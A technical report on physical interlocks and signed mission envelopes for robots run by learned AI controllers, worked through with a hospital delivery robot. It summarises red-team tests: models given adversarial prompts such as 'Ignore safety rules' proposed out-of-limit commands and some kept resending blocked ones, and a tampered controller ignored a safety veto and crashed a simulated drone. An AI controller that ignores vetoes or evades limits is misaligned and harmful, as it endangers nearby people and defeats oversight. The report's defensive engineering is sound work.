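# Physical interlocks for AI-driven robots: signed mission envelopes and safe behaviour when the connection is lost

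## What is a physical interlock, and why put one behind a learned controller?

A physical interlock is a mechanism that can stop or replace a machine's commands before the machine acts on them, and that works independently of whatever issued those commands. A familiar example is the door in a safety fence around a cutting machine. A switch on the door frame is part of the circuit that powers the motor, so opening the door cuts the power. This works even if the program running the machine has a bug or is the wrong version.

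A speed limit inside the machine's own program also restrains the machine, but whatever corrupts the program can corrupt the limit too. The definition therefore requires independence, which comes in degrees. A check can have its own code but share a computer with the thing it checks, or have its own computer but depend on the same sensors. The door switch shares nothing, because it has its own wiring and its own way of detecting that the door is open. Independence is harder to achieve on a moving robot, because a check on where the robot may go requires the robot's position, which often comes from the same cameras and scanners that the rest of the robot uses.

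The robots in this report have a learned controller, a trained model that outputs either motion commands or plans that other software turns into motion commands. The model learns its behaviour from recorded examples, and its output format usually permits a far wider range of commands than anyone wants. If one number sets the forward speed, the model can output any value that number can hold. An interlock for such a robot sits between the model's output and the actuators (the motors, brakes, grippers and valves that turn commands into motion or force). It has to check commands many times a second, so it is more complicated than a door switch and can fail in more ways.

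### A delivery robot in a hospital

Consider a robot that carries medicines from a hospital pharmacy to the wards. The figures below are illustrative assumptions and describe no particular product.

| Property | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Machine limit on speed | 1.5 m/s |
| Corridor speed limit for this mission | 1.0 m/s |
| Braking deceleration | 1.0 m/s² |
| Reaction delay | 0.1 s |
| Location of the learned controller | edge server in the hospital building |
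| Heartbeat interval | 0.1 s |

The machine limit applies to every trip the robot makes, while the corridor limit applies only to this delivery, which someone at the hospital approved along this corridor at no more than 1.0 m/s. This kind of approval is called a mission envelope. It specifies, among other things, the actions, places and speeds allowed on one mission, and it can narrow the machine limits but never widen them. A signed envelope also has a digital signature, which shows who approved it and that nobody has altered it since.

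An edge server is a computer near the robot. The usual reasons for using one, given in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), are that a remote data centre adds delay and a higher risk of interruption. The paper also reports that a desktop graphics card of the kind researchers use can draw 575 W, more than twice what a typical collaborative robot arm consumes, which helps explain why a designer might take the model off the robot. Moving the model into another room adds a wireless link that can fail. The heartbeat, a short message sent at fixed intervals, shows that the sender and the link still work.

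### From camera image to motion

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes how such robots operate as a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects actions, a controller computes commands from those actions, actuators apply them, and the next measurements show the result. On the delivery robot, the loop starts with a camera, which typically takes around 30 images a second. The robot sends an image to the edge server, where the learned controller combines it with the instruction ("take this box to ward 4") and returns target speeds and directions. The robot's own computer converts these into wheel speeds. The motor drives then adjust the current in each motor, typically thousands of times a second, until the wheels turn as commanded.

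The model is by far the slowest stage. Many current robot controllers are vision-language-action models. In the usual design, as *VLALagBench* (2026) describes it, a vision-language model encodes the camera images and the written instruction, and another component, the action expert, predicts the robot's next actions. Some models, such as OpenVLA, instead generate the motion as a string of discrete tokens, which software decodes into robot actions. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) puts one pass through such a model at 50 to 300 milliseconds, while the servos in a robot's joints need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. The gap is wider in factories. According to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026), most of these models run 3 to 10 times a second, while industrial robot controllers need input at least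 500 times a second.

The common remedy is to have the model output several future commands, called an action chunk, from one observation. The robot executes them while the model computes the next chunk. Chunks typically cover half a second to two seconds, and the robot does not have to execute all of one. In a worked example from *VLALagBench*, the model outputs ten actions, the robot executes five, and a new chunk replaces the other five.

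So a slow model can drive a fast robot, but only by letting the robot move on old information. No new image affects the commands during the executed part of a chunk. If a nurse steps out of a doorway at that moment, only the underlying motor control responds, and it keeps enforcing the commanded motion whether or not that is appropriate. *When to Switch* (2026) notes that the later actions in a long chunk become unreliable without new observations. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) reports this problem with a vision-language-action model on a legged robot with an arm. Chunks of fifteen actions, at five actions a second, kept running after they had stopped matching the camera view, and the developers settled on ten. The robot's legged base accepted only momentary commands, so the developers also had to decide what it should do when its commands ran out. They used a separate program thread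 that sent the base a message 50 times a second and set its velocity to zero between the model's outputs.

A robot can also receive commands at a high rate despite a long delay between each image and the motion that follows from it. The robotic endoscope in *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) receives 20 motor commands a second from a model that takes 70 milliseconds per pass and predicts one second ahead. Image capture, preprocessing, communication, queueing and the actuator's response all add to the delay, so an engineer can infer very little from the command rate about how old the image behind each command is.

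Successive chunks can also disagree where they meet. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* describes averaging their overlapping predictions as one repair. This is harmless when the differences are small, but if one chunk passes a parked trolley on the left and the next passes it on the right, the average goes through the trolley. An interlock that inspected each chunk as it left the server could approve both and still let the collision happen, so the interlock has to inspect the command that the motors will receive.

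### Why testing the model is not enough

Engineers can often check the states of a simple machine program one by one. A vision-language-action model, however, takes a stream of images and a sentence as input, and no test campaign covers more than a small fraction of the possible combinations. The robot's own motion also changes what the camera sees next, so a small error can lead to a situation that no test contained. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) points out that static benchmarks can miss failures that emerge only when the robot acts and observes in a loop. After retraining, test results for the old version may not hold for the new one.

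Incomplete testing is a bigger problem because the model often gives no sign of trouble. The review is about silent failures, in which a system keeps operating with high apparent confidence on a wrong or incomplete picture of the world. The causes include sensor drift, objects that block the view, scenes unlike the training data, and "hallucinated affordances", where a model treats a surface, gap or tool as usable when it is not.

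The review's main example is a warehouse robot told to move to a pallet. Its map is out of date, or another pallet blocks its view, and the model proposes a shortcut down the aisle. In this example, the robot needs 0.95 m to stop but can rely on only 0.8 m of clearance. A filter for harmful instructions passes the request because moving to a pallet is not malicious. The low-level controller may also pass it if it treats the old map as valid. The software does not crash, and no alarm sounds before the robot moves.

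The formal definition is stricter than the example suggests. Let M = 1 if the command would pass the safety check given the true state of the world, and let V = 1 if the evidence available at the time was good enough to act on. A silent failure occurs when

*the check authorises the command, and (M = 0 or V = 0).*

Because of the "or" in the definition, a robot that rounds a blind corner on an outdated map has failed silently even if it meets nobody, since V was 0. The definition also concerns the check's decision, so an interlock can fail silently too. An interlock that reads the same outdated map as the model will tend to approve the same mistake, even if its code is entirely separate. The door switch's independent sensing helps prevent this.

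The model's own confidence score is an unreliable alarm because it comes from the same computation as the command. If that computation starts from a false map, a high score means only that the command fits the false map. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs do somewhat better because they can flag a scene unlike the training data, but they cannot determine whether a particular command in that scene is acceptable.

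The review surveys existing literature and reports no experiments of its own. Its author, Or, is the founder and chief executive of a company, STATE16. The real-world incidents it describes, such as the 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, come from automated driving, and Or presents them as analogues because none involved a vision-language-action model. The review makes a good case that silent failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often they do. As evidence that outside checks help, it cites RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots controlled by language models, which cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5% in its developers' tests. Those tests covered plans in a particular experimental setting, which is different from checking wheel speeds in a corridor. Or also says that the thesis would be undermined by benchmarks in which model confidence or low-level safety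 filters alone consistently prevented silent failures across many kinds of robot.

Developers could in principle build the safeguards into the models. Kube and colleagues, at Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, looked for evidence that they had. They derived 149 criteria for industrial readiness from the literature on industrial robotics and applied them to the publications behind 324 models capable of handling objects. This required 48,276 yes-or-no decisions, far too many for people to make, so they used a language model, GPT-5.1. They gave it one paper and one criterion at a time and told it to answer no unless the paper clearly supported a yes.

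The best model, Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12% of the criteria. Only 3.4% of the models met any criterion on safety and compliance, and 4.9% met any on real-time performance. For the criterion on reacting safely in real time, GPT-5.1 found relevant material in 81% of the papers but a fulfilled requirement in only 0.3%.

These scores reflect only what the papers report, though, and a laboratory that relies on a fence around its test robot may not write about safety. The evidence that GPT-5.1 grades reliably comes from three papers that an expert also assessed. The two agreed on 96.6% of 447 decisions, but the expert answered yes only 31 times, so a grader that always answered no would have agreed on 93%. GPT-5.1 missed 7 of those 31, so the true scores are probably somewhat higher than the published ones, though they are unlikely to be high. For Gemini Robotics 1.5, the expert and GPT-5.1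 each counted 18 fulfilled criteria out of 149. The survey's last literature search was in October 2025, so it misses a year of newer models, and it covers manipulation, which is only part of what a delivery robot might do. Even so, a hospital that buys a robot with such a model inside should assume that the safeguards have to come from outside the model, unless the supplier can show otherwise.

### Safe and approved

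An interlock on the delivery robot has to check both that a commanded motion is safe and that someone approved it. Suppose the order is for room 14 and the robot takes the medicines to room 12. It keeps below the speed limit, gives way to everyone in the corridor and stops gently at the door. Every motion is safe, so a mechanism that checks only for collisions would allow every command on the way, even though nobody approved a delivery to room 12. An approved motion can also be unsafe, for example when the robot follows its approved route at its approved speed but somebody has left a bed across the corridor.

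Or distinguishes these as physical feasibility (whether the machine can carry out the action within its physical constraints) and operational validity (whether the rules for this place and mission allow it). Even strong mathematical methods for avoiding collisions do not determine whether the site's rules permit an action. Writing the rules into the model's instructions does not help much either. A model can interpret an instruction with full confidence and still ignore a rule specific to the building, and its output format still permits 1.5 m/s in a corridor with a limit of 1.0 m/s.

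The two questions also need different information at different times. A pharmacist can sign an approval in the morning for a delivery to room 14 in the afternoon. But no one can know in the morning whether the corridor will be clear when the robot gets there, so the safety check needs fresh measurements for as long as the robot moves. The approval check mostly compares a command with the signed envelope, but it also depends on knowing where the robot is. If the robot's position estimate is off by one door, the robot can deliver to room 12 even though every comparison with the envelope is correct for room 14.

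## Where in the robot can a command be stopped?

A command travels from the delivery robot's learned controller through several computers and then through the electronics that power the wheel motors. An interlock can stop it at any of these points, and a robot can have more than one interlock. An interlock's position determines how quickly it reacts, what information it has for judging a command, and which faults would disable both it and the controller.

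In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando proposes placing functions that need broad context and tolerate delay closer to the cloud, and the authority to stop the robot closer to the motors. Under this arrangement, a cloud system may propose plans but cannot directly stop the robot. An edge node approves, rejects or modifies the proposals, and the robot's own controllers have final authority over motion. The table below follows this order but divides the robot into finer steps.

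| Place | Reaction time | Information available | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud data centre | seconds or longer | orders, building plans, records of the whole fleet | a lost connection; a stolen account |
| Edge node | milliseconds to seconds | camera images, map, planned path, mission envelope | a lost wireless link; an intruder on the server; a crash that also stops the learned controller |
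| Software gate on the robot's computer | 0.1 to 0.2 s in one simulation | each command, estimated position, distances to obstacles | a program that sends commands around the gate; a crash of the shared operating system |
| Isolated safety partition | probably milliseconds | heartbeats, commanded values, preset limits | a fault in the shared chip or in the software that divides it |
| Safety controller | up to tens of milliseconds | emergency-stop buttons, safety scanners, wheel speed | a wrong setting; a hazard outside the scanners' view |
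| Motor drive | up to tens of milliseconds | motor speed, torque and shaft position | a wrong limit; a faulty speed sensor |
| Power and brakes | microseconds for a simple circuit, longer for a mechanical brake | whether the enabling signal is present | worn brakes; relay contacts that have welded shut |

Most of these times are rough ranges that Ando gives without measurements, and an engineer would replace them with figures from data sheets. The software gate's figure comes from *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026), which used simulated drones and measured 100 to 190 milliseconds between a dangerous distance reading and a software check's reaction. The paper puts the reaction time of an analogue comparator, a circuit that compares two voltages, in the microseconds.

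These differences matter little for a slow robot. With a reaction delay of 0.1 s, the delivery robot needs 0.6 m to stop from 1.0 m/s, including 0.5 m of braking. Cutting the delay to 0.02 s would save only 8 cm. A cloud check that took two seconds would add about 2 m, so it would be too slow for anything that might step into the corridor. Speed is therefore a good reason to put the check on or near the robot, but independence is a better reason than speed to choose one place on the robot over another.

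### Information and independence

All the current to the robot's wheels flows through the motor drives. A speed limit inside a drive therefore applies to every command, whichever program sent it. A check on the edge server covers only the commands that pass through it, so a technician's laptop plugged into the robot, or an intruder's program on the robot's own computer, could still turn the wheels.

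But a drive has very little information. Suppose the robot is heading for room 12 at 0.8 m/s with the medicines for room 14. The drive measures the same speed, torque and shaft position as it would on the way to the correct room. These measurements are also the same whether the corridor ahead is empty or has a bed across it. The edge server has the order, the map and the camera images, so a check there could catch both problems. But the learned controller uses the same map and images, so the check would tend to make the same mistakes.

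The central trade-off in placing an interlock is that a check closer to the planner can take the room and the object into account, but shares more of the planner's failures. A check near the motor is hard to circumvent and shares few of those failures, but it can only measure speed, torque and position. It is also much simpler. Comparing a measured speed with a fixed number takes a few lines of code, which engineers can test far more thoroughly than a program that recognises beds.

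A low-level check also can't correct bad information from higher layers. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey how faults spread between parts of a robot and point out that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same error in a laser scanner. If the scanner reports a clear path where there is a wall, the planner may send the robot into it. The motor drive will carry out that plan as long as the speed is within its limit.

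Designers can sometimes split one rule between two places. The corridor limit of 1.0 m/s depends on where the robot is, and the drive has no map. Software with access to the map can select the limit, and the drive can enforce it. If the software selects the wrong limit, the robot might travel faster than it should in the corridor, but the drive always enforces the machine limit of 1.5 m/s. At that speed, the stopping distance grows from 0.6 m to almost 1.3 m.

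### What a motor drive can do

The standard IEC 61800-5-2 defines safety functions that are built into many industrial drives. *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, by the factory safety equipment maker Pilz, matches three of these functions to the stop categories in IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Function | What the drive does | Stop category |
|---|---|---|
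| Safe torque off (STO) | stops supplying the power that produces torque | 0 |
| Safe stop 1 (SS1) | slows the motor under control, then applies safe torque off | 1 |
| Safe stop 2 (SS2) | slows the motor under control, then keeps the power on and monitors the standstill | 2 |
| Safely limited speed (SLS) | monitors the speed and stops the motor if it exceeds a limit | none of its own |

Safe torque off removes the motor's torque but doesn't brake it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describe the function as a way to help prevent an unintended start, and a motor that is already turning coasts to a standstill. From 1.0 m/s, the delivery robot would roll 2.5 m if rolling friction alone slowed it at 0.2 m/s², compared with 0.5 m if its brakes achieved the assumed 1.0 m/s². An arm holding a heavy object can fall when the torque is removed, because gravity still pulls on it. For such cases,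 ABB's *Typical safety functions* recommends safe brake control, which operates a mechanical holding brake.

Robot arms usually have brakes in their joints, which affect how the arm moves during a category 0 stop. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of the company's arms brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path and loses power once it stands still. An arm reaching between two shelves could hit one if it left its path.

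A category 1 stop relies on the motor and its drive to do the braking. ABB's *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes how the IRC5, an industrial robot controller, removes power about one second after a category 1 stop begins. If the braking failed and only a timer supervised the stop, the fault could continue until the timer ran out. In that second, the delivery robot would travel another metre. Some drives monitor the deceleration and can cut power as soon as the motor fails to slow as planned.

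The third category, category 2, suits a robot that has to hold something in place after stopping. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes it as a stop that leaves power available to the drives. Motion Control Tips explains that safe stop 2 ends in a safe operating stop, in which the drive keeps power available and monitors that the motor stays still. Because power remains available, category 2 is unsuitable for an emergency stop, and Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* excludes it from that use.

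Safely limited speed is the closest of these functions to the limits in a mission envelope. In ABB's description, the drive monitors the motor's speed and triggers a stop if it exceeds the limit. A similar function, which Pilz calls safely monitored speed, only reports the violation. This can be the right choice for a machine with several motors. If the left wheel's drive cut its own torque while the right wheel kept driving, the delivery robot would swing to the left, possibly into a person. Pilz describes systems in which each drive reports the violation and a higher-level safety controller brakes all the motors together.

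The safety controller also needs a way to command the drives without going through the robot's ordinary software. SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety subfunctions* requires an external safety controller or safety relay to switch the drive's Safe Torque Off (STO) input. On the delivery robot, a wire from the safety controller to each drive would let the controller remove torque even if the main computer kept sending commands to accelerate. Safety standards use performance levels to grade how reliable such a circuit must be.

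### A gate in front of the model

Much higher up, a gate can inspect a model's request before it becomes a motion command. Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *ROSClaw*, built such a gate for robots that run ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software in which programs exchange messages over named channels. A general-purpose language model controls the robot by calling tools, such as those that send a velocity or set a navigation goal. Before each call runs, a validator checks it against a list of permitted channels and functions and against limits on forward and turning speed. The validator allows the call or blocks it and returns a reason, so that the model can try something else. A log records each attempt, including the blocked ones.

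The list of permitted functions matters as much as the speed limits, because a model that can't command 2 m/s on the usual channel might use another channel that also moves the wheels, or change a setting that controls the speed. For their small wheeled robot, Cardenas and colleagues allowed the velocity channel, navigation goals and sensor readings, and blocked all changes to settings.

They then gave four models ten adversarial instructions, such as "Ignore safety rules", and repeated each ten times. The validator blocked at least one call in 9% of the trials with GPT-5.2, 14% with Claude Opus 4.6, 31% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% with Llama 4 Maverick. The paper reports that no forbidden action got through, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The scoring used the validator's own decisions, so a dangerous call that it wrongly allowed would not have counted as an attempted violation.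 The results do show that the models often proposed commands outside the limits, and that the validator stopped the violations its rules covered.

In the same experiments, Cardenas and colleagues hid the numerical limits from GPT-5.2 while still enforcing them. The share of trials with a blocked call rose from 9% to 12%. In ROSA, a comparable framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it rose from 14% to 22%. Telling the model its limits therefore reduces violations, but the gate still has many to block.

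ROSClaw's check covers only commands that pass through ROSClaw. When the model sets a navigation goal, the validator checks that the model may use the navigation function, and other software then chooses the robot's speeds along the route. Cardenas and colleagues offer an optional guard that blocks forward motion within 0.35 m of an obstacle, but say that collision avoidance in general needs further layers. The models take 1 to 3 seconds to produce each tool call, so the check suits decisions about tasks, and faster controllers have to handle someone stepping into the robot's path.

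Some models kept sending the same command after it was blocked, which accounted for 19% of the failures that Cardenas and colleagues analysed. The framework had no automatic way to break this loop. The researchers plan to add a limit on retries, after which the robot would stop or switch to a fallback.

### Who carries out the veto

A safety check cannot stop an unsafe command if the program that sent the command can ignore the result. Guarded Swarms, a design that Borghoff and colleagues simulated, is the clearest test of this. In the simulation, two flying drones and a ground vehicle protect a stretch of coast against an intruding drone. On each vehicle, a program called a worker turns the mission into motion commands. A separate program, the virtual safety board, checks measurements such as distance to obstacles, tilt and battery charge. The board stands in for an analogue circuit that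 the designers want to build later.

In the first version, the board sent its verdict to the worker, and the worker was supposed to hold the vehicle still after a veto. Borghoff and colleagues then replaced the worker with a tampered one that flew a drone towards a building and ignored the veto. The drone hit the building at 4.94 m/s in all ten runs. An average of 18 unsafe commands per run reached the autopilot.

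They then added a gate between the worker and the autopilot that forwarded a command only if the board had approved it, and changed nothing else. No unsafe command reached the autopilot, and the drone stopped about 5.9 m from the building in all ten runs. The veto took effect within about 95 milliseconds of the laser sensor reporting a distance below 10 m. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 28%, at the 95% confidence level. Without the gate, though, the drone had collided in all ten runs, and that difference is much too large to be chance.

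In another attack, Borghoff and colleagues left the worker intact and inserted a false order into the channel that assigns missions. The channel didn't authenticate its messages, so the system sent a drone towards a building. The board prevented a collision in every run, whether the gate or the intact worker applied the veto. A test that only forged orders would have missed the flaw in the first version. Tests of an interlock should also include the case in which the program it restrains ignores a veto.

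The safety board failed to prevent a collision in an earlier version of the simulation, when a fault in the assignment software sent both drones after the same target. Each drone measured distance with a single forward-pointing laser beam, and the other drone approached from outside it. After the impact, the board detected the dangerous tilt, but it could only command the autopilot to hold position, which doesn't right a tipped drone. The board needed sensors in every direction and direct control over the motors.

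### When the check and the controller fail together

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables two parts meant to protect against each other's failures. Suppose, for illustration, that the learned controller issues a dangerous command on one trip in 1,000, and the interlock is out of order on one trip in 1,000. If the two problems are independent, they coincide on one trip in a million. If a tenth of the interlock's failures have a cause that also makes the controller dangerous, the problems coincide on about one trip in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Reliability engineers call this shared fraction the beta factor. Eliminating all the interlock's other failures would barely change the result, so reducing what the two parts share does more for safety than improving the interlock's own code.

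A robot's main computer and its safety controller can share a power supply, so a failing battery may shut down both at once. This is harmless if the brakes need power to stay released, because they engage when the power fails. If the brakes need power to engage, the battery fault leaves the robot unable to stop.

A shared processor or sensor is harder to make harmless. In *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues describe this problem in commercial drones. Many have a geofence, a software limit on where the drone may fly, that shares the autopilot's processor, operating system and sensors. If the autopilot fails, the geofence fails with it. Most geofences also rely entirely on satellite positioning. Tall buildings can block or reflect the signals, so a second receiver would often go wrong in the same places as the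 first.

A clock is easier to overlook, but a safety check needs one to judge whether a sensor reading is recent. When Borghoff and colleagues held the safety board's clock at zero, the board rejected every command in all ten runs, even though the sensors were working. This is safe, but anyone who can stop the clock can keep the vehicle on the ground.

Freezing the clock at a plausible time had the opposite effect. In a separate test of the board alone, the sensors stopped sending data. With a running clock and a limit of 5 seconds, the board detected the old readings after about 5.02 seconds. With the frozen clock, it never detected them and kept using the last values. A distance check still worked because it compares a reading with a threshold and doesn't use the time. Borghoff and colleagues recommend giving the safety board its own free-running timer.

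In the simulation, the safety board, the gate and the planning software all ran on the same computer and exchanged messages through the same system. In one of five runs that tested the board alone, one command out of 400 got through during a veto, which the paper attributes to timing variations on the shared system. The experiments support separating the gate from the worker, but only tests on separate hardware could show whether the arrangement would survive a failure or takeover of the whole computer.

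### A separate part of the same chip

Separate hardware adds expense, takes up space and needs more wiring, so robot makers often want to run everything on one chip. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design meant to keep some of the independence of separate hardware on a single chip. It uses a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer's processor cores, memory and devices among several systems. One partition runs ordinary Linux with cameras and applications, another runs the fast motor control, and a third, the Safe IO Cell, supervises both.

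The Safe IO Cell controls the electrical lines that enable the motors, operate the brake relays and trigger the emergency stop. If it switches off the motor-enable line, the motors stop even if the control partition keeps sending motion commands. It monitors heartbeats from the other partitions and compares commanded values with preset limits. The cell can both decide to stop the robot and carry out that decision, which avoids the flaw in the first version of Guarded Swarms.

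Yen and colleagues were particularly concerned about people who adapt a robot after buying it. A factory engineer may adjust a force limit or the motor control settings without knowing how this affects the robot's timing. In their design, a service checks such changes and applies each one as a whole inside the control partition. If a change fails the check, the robot keeps its last good settings.

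They measured the timing of the motor control, which runs 1,000 times a second. They recorded ten minutes of network traffic with all the software sharing the system, then replayed the same workload with the partitions in place.

| Deviation from the normal cycle time | Shared system | Separate partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 12.58 µs | 1.95 µs |
| Exceeded in 1% of cycles | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
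| Largest | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Share of cycles off by more than 50 µs | 2.04% | 0% |

The partitions kept the camera software from disturbing the motor control. Even the shared system never missed a complete cycle, however, so the improvement matters mainly for precise, coordinated movement. Yen and colleagues didn't test the emergency stop itself or measure how long the Safe IO Cell takes to stop the motors. They left testing fault detection with deliberately corrupted, delayed or dropped messages to future work.

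All three partitions still depend on one chip, one power supply and one hypervisor. If the chip loses power, the motor-enable signal disappears and the motors stop, as long as the circuit requires a live signal. If the chip freezes, the signal may stay on, and the partition that should switch it off is frozen too. A small timer outside the chip would cover this case by stopping the motors unless it receives regular pulses.

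### A separate device

Safeguard, a prototype from NASA's Langley Research Center, goes further. It is a self-contained box mounted on a drone to keep the drone inside an approved area, and it has its own satellite receiver, motion sensors and altimeter. Dill and colleagues had in mind incidents such as one in 2010, when an MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, stopped responding to commands and flew into protected airspace around Washington.

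Before the flight, the operator loads one area in which the drone must stay and any number of areas that it must avoid. Each is a polygon with a lowest and a highest altitude. The edge of an area is the hard boundary, which the drone must never cross. Safeguard continuously calculates ε, the greatest distance that the drone could travel if its motors lost power at that moment. It then places two more boundaries in front of the hard one:

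*terminate boundary: at distance ε from the hard boundary*

*warning boundary: at a distance that scales with ρε, where ρ > 1*

At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the pilot or autopilot, which can still turn the drone around. If the drone reaches the terminate boundary anyway, Safeguard sends a second signal that can cut power to the motors. The operator chooses ρ, and a larger value leaves more room for a correction but keeps the drone further from the edge of its area.

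The same calculation works on the ground. Suppose the delivery robot must not pass a fire door, and brakes that engage without power slow it at 1.0 m/s². When the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s, ε is 0.6 m, including the distance it travels during the reaction delay, so the power must go off 0.6 m before the door. If the warning distance is ρε and ρ is 1.5, the warning comes at 0.9 m. At 0.5 m/s, ε falls to about 0.18 m, so the robot can get much closer to the door before the power must go off.

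Cutting the power to a wheeled robot also does much less harm than cutting it to a drone in flight. Dill and colleagues accept a crash in an empty field but suggest adding a parachute for flights near people. In many of their test flights, the second signal made the drone land, which spared the test vehicles.

Because Safeguard has a narrow task, its developers could check its logic unusually thoroughly. They proved mathematically that many of the core functions that decide whether a point lies inside a polygon are correct. The proofs assume infinitely precise numbers, which no computer has, so the developers also ran the code on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Wherever the code and the mathematical specification disagreed, they checked that the point lay very close to an edge. They also installed the box on many multi-rotor drones and flew some of them close to buildings to disturb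 the satellite signal. The paper does not report how many tests succeeded or failed, and the prototype used ordinary commercial hardware.

Safeguard is independent of the autopilot but still depends on satellites to determine its position. The developers added a second positioning system that uses ground transmitters for places with poor reception. A hospital robot would need something similar, since satellite positioning is unreliable indoors. It could use floor markers with their own reader, for example.

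### Covering the delivery robot

The hospital could put safeguards at several of these places. The edge server would compare the planned route with the order. A gate on the robot's computer would check each command against the mission envelope. A safety controller with its own scanner would stop the robot for people and beds. The drives would enforce the 1.5 m/s speed limit, and the brakes would engage whenever the power failed.

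If an intruder takes over both the edge server and the robot's main computer, the robot still can't exceed 1.5 m/s and still stops for obstacles that the scanner detects. But the intruder can send the medicines to room 12 without approval, because every check that involves the room runs on a computer the intruder now controls.

In *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) propose moving part of the approval check into a programmable hardware circuit between the planning software and the physical safety layer. The software would reduce each request to a short record with fields such as a topic number, a sender, a confidence level, a time and an expiry period. The circuit would release an action only if the record was still valid and the required approval was present. The check would have fixed timing and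 would not run the planner's code. The paper presents a concept, with no prototype or measurements.

Such a circuit could block a delivery that nobody had approved, but it would still rely on software to fill in the record correctly. If the compromised computer recorded room 12 as room 14, the circuit would detect a valid approval and let the robot continue. To catch this, the hardware would need to check the robot's location independently, for example by having the safety controller directly read a marker at each door.

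## What does a mission envelope contain, and who sets its limits?

A mission envelope is a set of pairs, each made up of a state and an action the robot may take in that state. The state includes the robot's position, its load, the time and the stage of the mission. For the delivery robot, the set can include opening the lid in the bay outside room 14 but not opening it in the corridor. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for checking a robot's actions against a signed mission, uses an equivalent definition, a function that returns the allowed actions for each state and time.

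The machine, the site and the mission each have their own limits, and a command has to satisfy all of them:

*E = E(machine) ∩ E(site) ∩ E(mission)*

For speeds, this means taking the lowest limit. If the machine limit is 1.5 m/s, the hospital's corridor limit for all robots is 1.2 m/s and the mission limit is 1.0 m/s, the robot may drive at up to 1.0 m/s. If the pharmacist typed 10 as the mission limit by mistake, the robot still could not exceed 1.2 m/s. The overlap can also be empty. If the only route to room 14 crosses an area that the hospital has closed to robots, no envelope permits the delivery, and the software should report this before anyone signs.

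Site limits let the same robot work under different rules in different places. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes "environment profiles" for this purpose. A simulation profile relaxes the force limits and needs no human approval, while a profile for spaces shared with people restricts movement and requires approval for some actions. However, if a robot on a hospital ward loads the simulation profile, its checker will enforce the wrong limits even when the checker is working correctly.

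The checker refuses any action that the envelope does not list. If the envelope listed forbidden actions instead, someone would have to foresee every action that should be refused. Missing numbers need a separate rule, because a program could treat a blank speed limit as zero, as unlimited or as the site's limit. Chepuri and Srivastava's design refuses an action when a required field is missing.

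### From an order to numbers

The pharmacist's order is "take this box to room 14". A checker can't evaluate that sentence, so someone has to convert it into fields with definite values. The values below are again illustrative.

| Field | Value for this delivery |
|---|---|
| Robot | unit 7 |
| Actions | drive, wait, open and close the lid, call for help |
| Object | box M-318, at most 5 kg |
| Regions | pharmacy bay, corridor, handover bay of room 14 |
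| Speed and force | limits for each region, listed below |
| Tools and sensors | laser scanner, box reader, navigation camera without recording |
| Time window | 14:00 to 14:30 |
| Stage conditions | with the box aboard, the lid opens only when the robot stands still in the handover bay; after the handover, the robot may only return to the pharmacy |
| Reference data | map of floor 2, version 37; metres, seconds, newtons, kilograms |

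Each region becomes a polygon on the map. Here the polygons are rectangles, so two opposite corners define each one. The x-axis runs along the corridor, starting at the pharmacy.

| Region | Opposite corners (x, y), in metres | Top speed | Force of the lid motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy bay | (−3, 0) and (0, 3) | 0.3 m/s | 30 N |
| Corridor | (0, 0) and (40, 2.4) | 1.0 m/s | 0 N |
| Handover bay, room 14 | (30, 2.4) and (32, 4.4) | 0.3 m/s | 30 N |

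While the robot carries the box along the corridor, the checker allows a driving command with speed *v* if all of these hold:

*robot = 7, box = M-318, 14:00 ≤ t ≤ 14:30, 0 ≤ x ≤ 40, 0 ≤ y ≤ 2.4, |v| ≤ 1.0*

At 14:12, with the robot at (12, 1.1), a command to drive at 0.8 m/s passes and one to drive at 1.2 m/s fails. The check uses the absolute value of *v* because a robot reversing at −1.4 m/s would otherwise pass. The bay outside room 12, four metres before the one outside room 14, is in no listed region, so the robot may not enter it and the checker needs no rule about room 12.

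These tests only compare numbers and labels, but the checker also has to allow for the robot's size and for errors in its position. If a round robot is 0.6 m across and its position may be off by 0.1 m, its centre has to stay 0.4 m from the walls. In the 2.4 m corridor, this leaves a strip 1.6 m wide for the centre to move in. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) uses a similar margin for robot arms, widening each forbidden zone by 8 cm. Its limits also stay the same when developers replace the module that controls the arm's skills, so a new version has no wider permissions than the old one.

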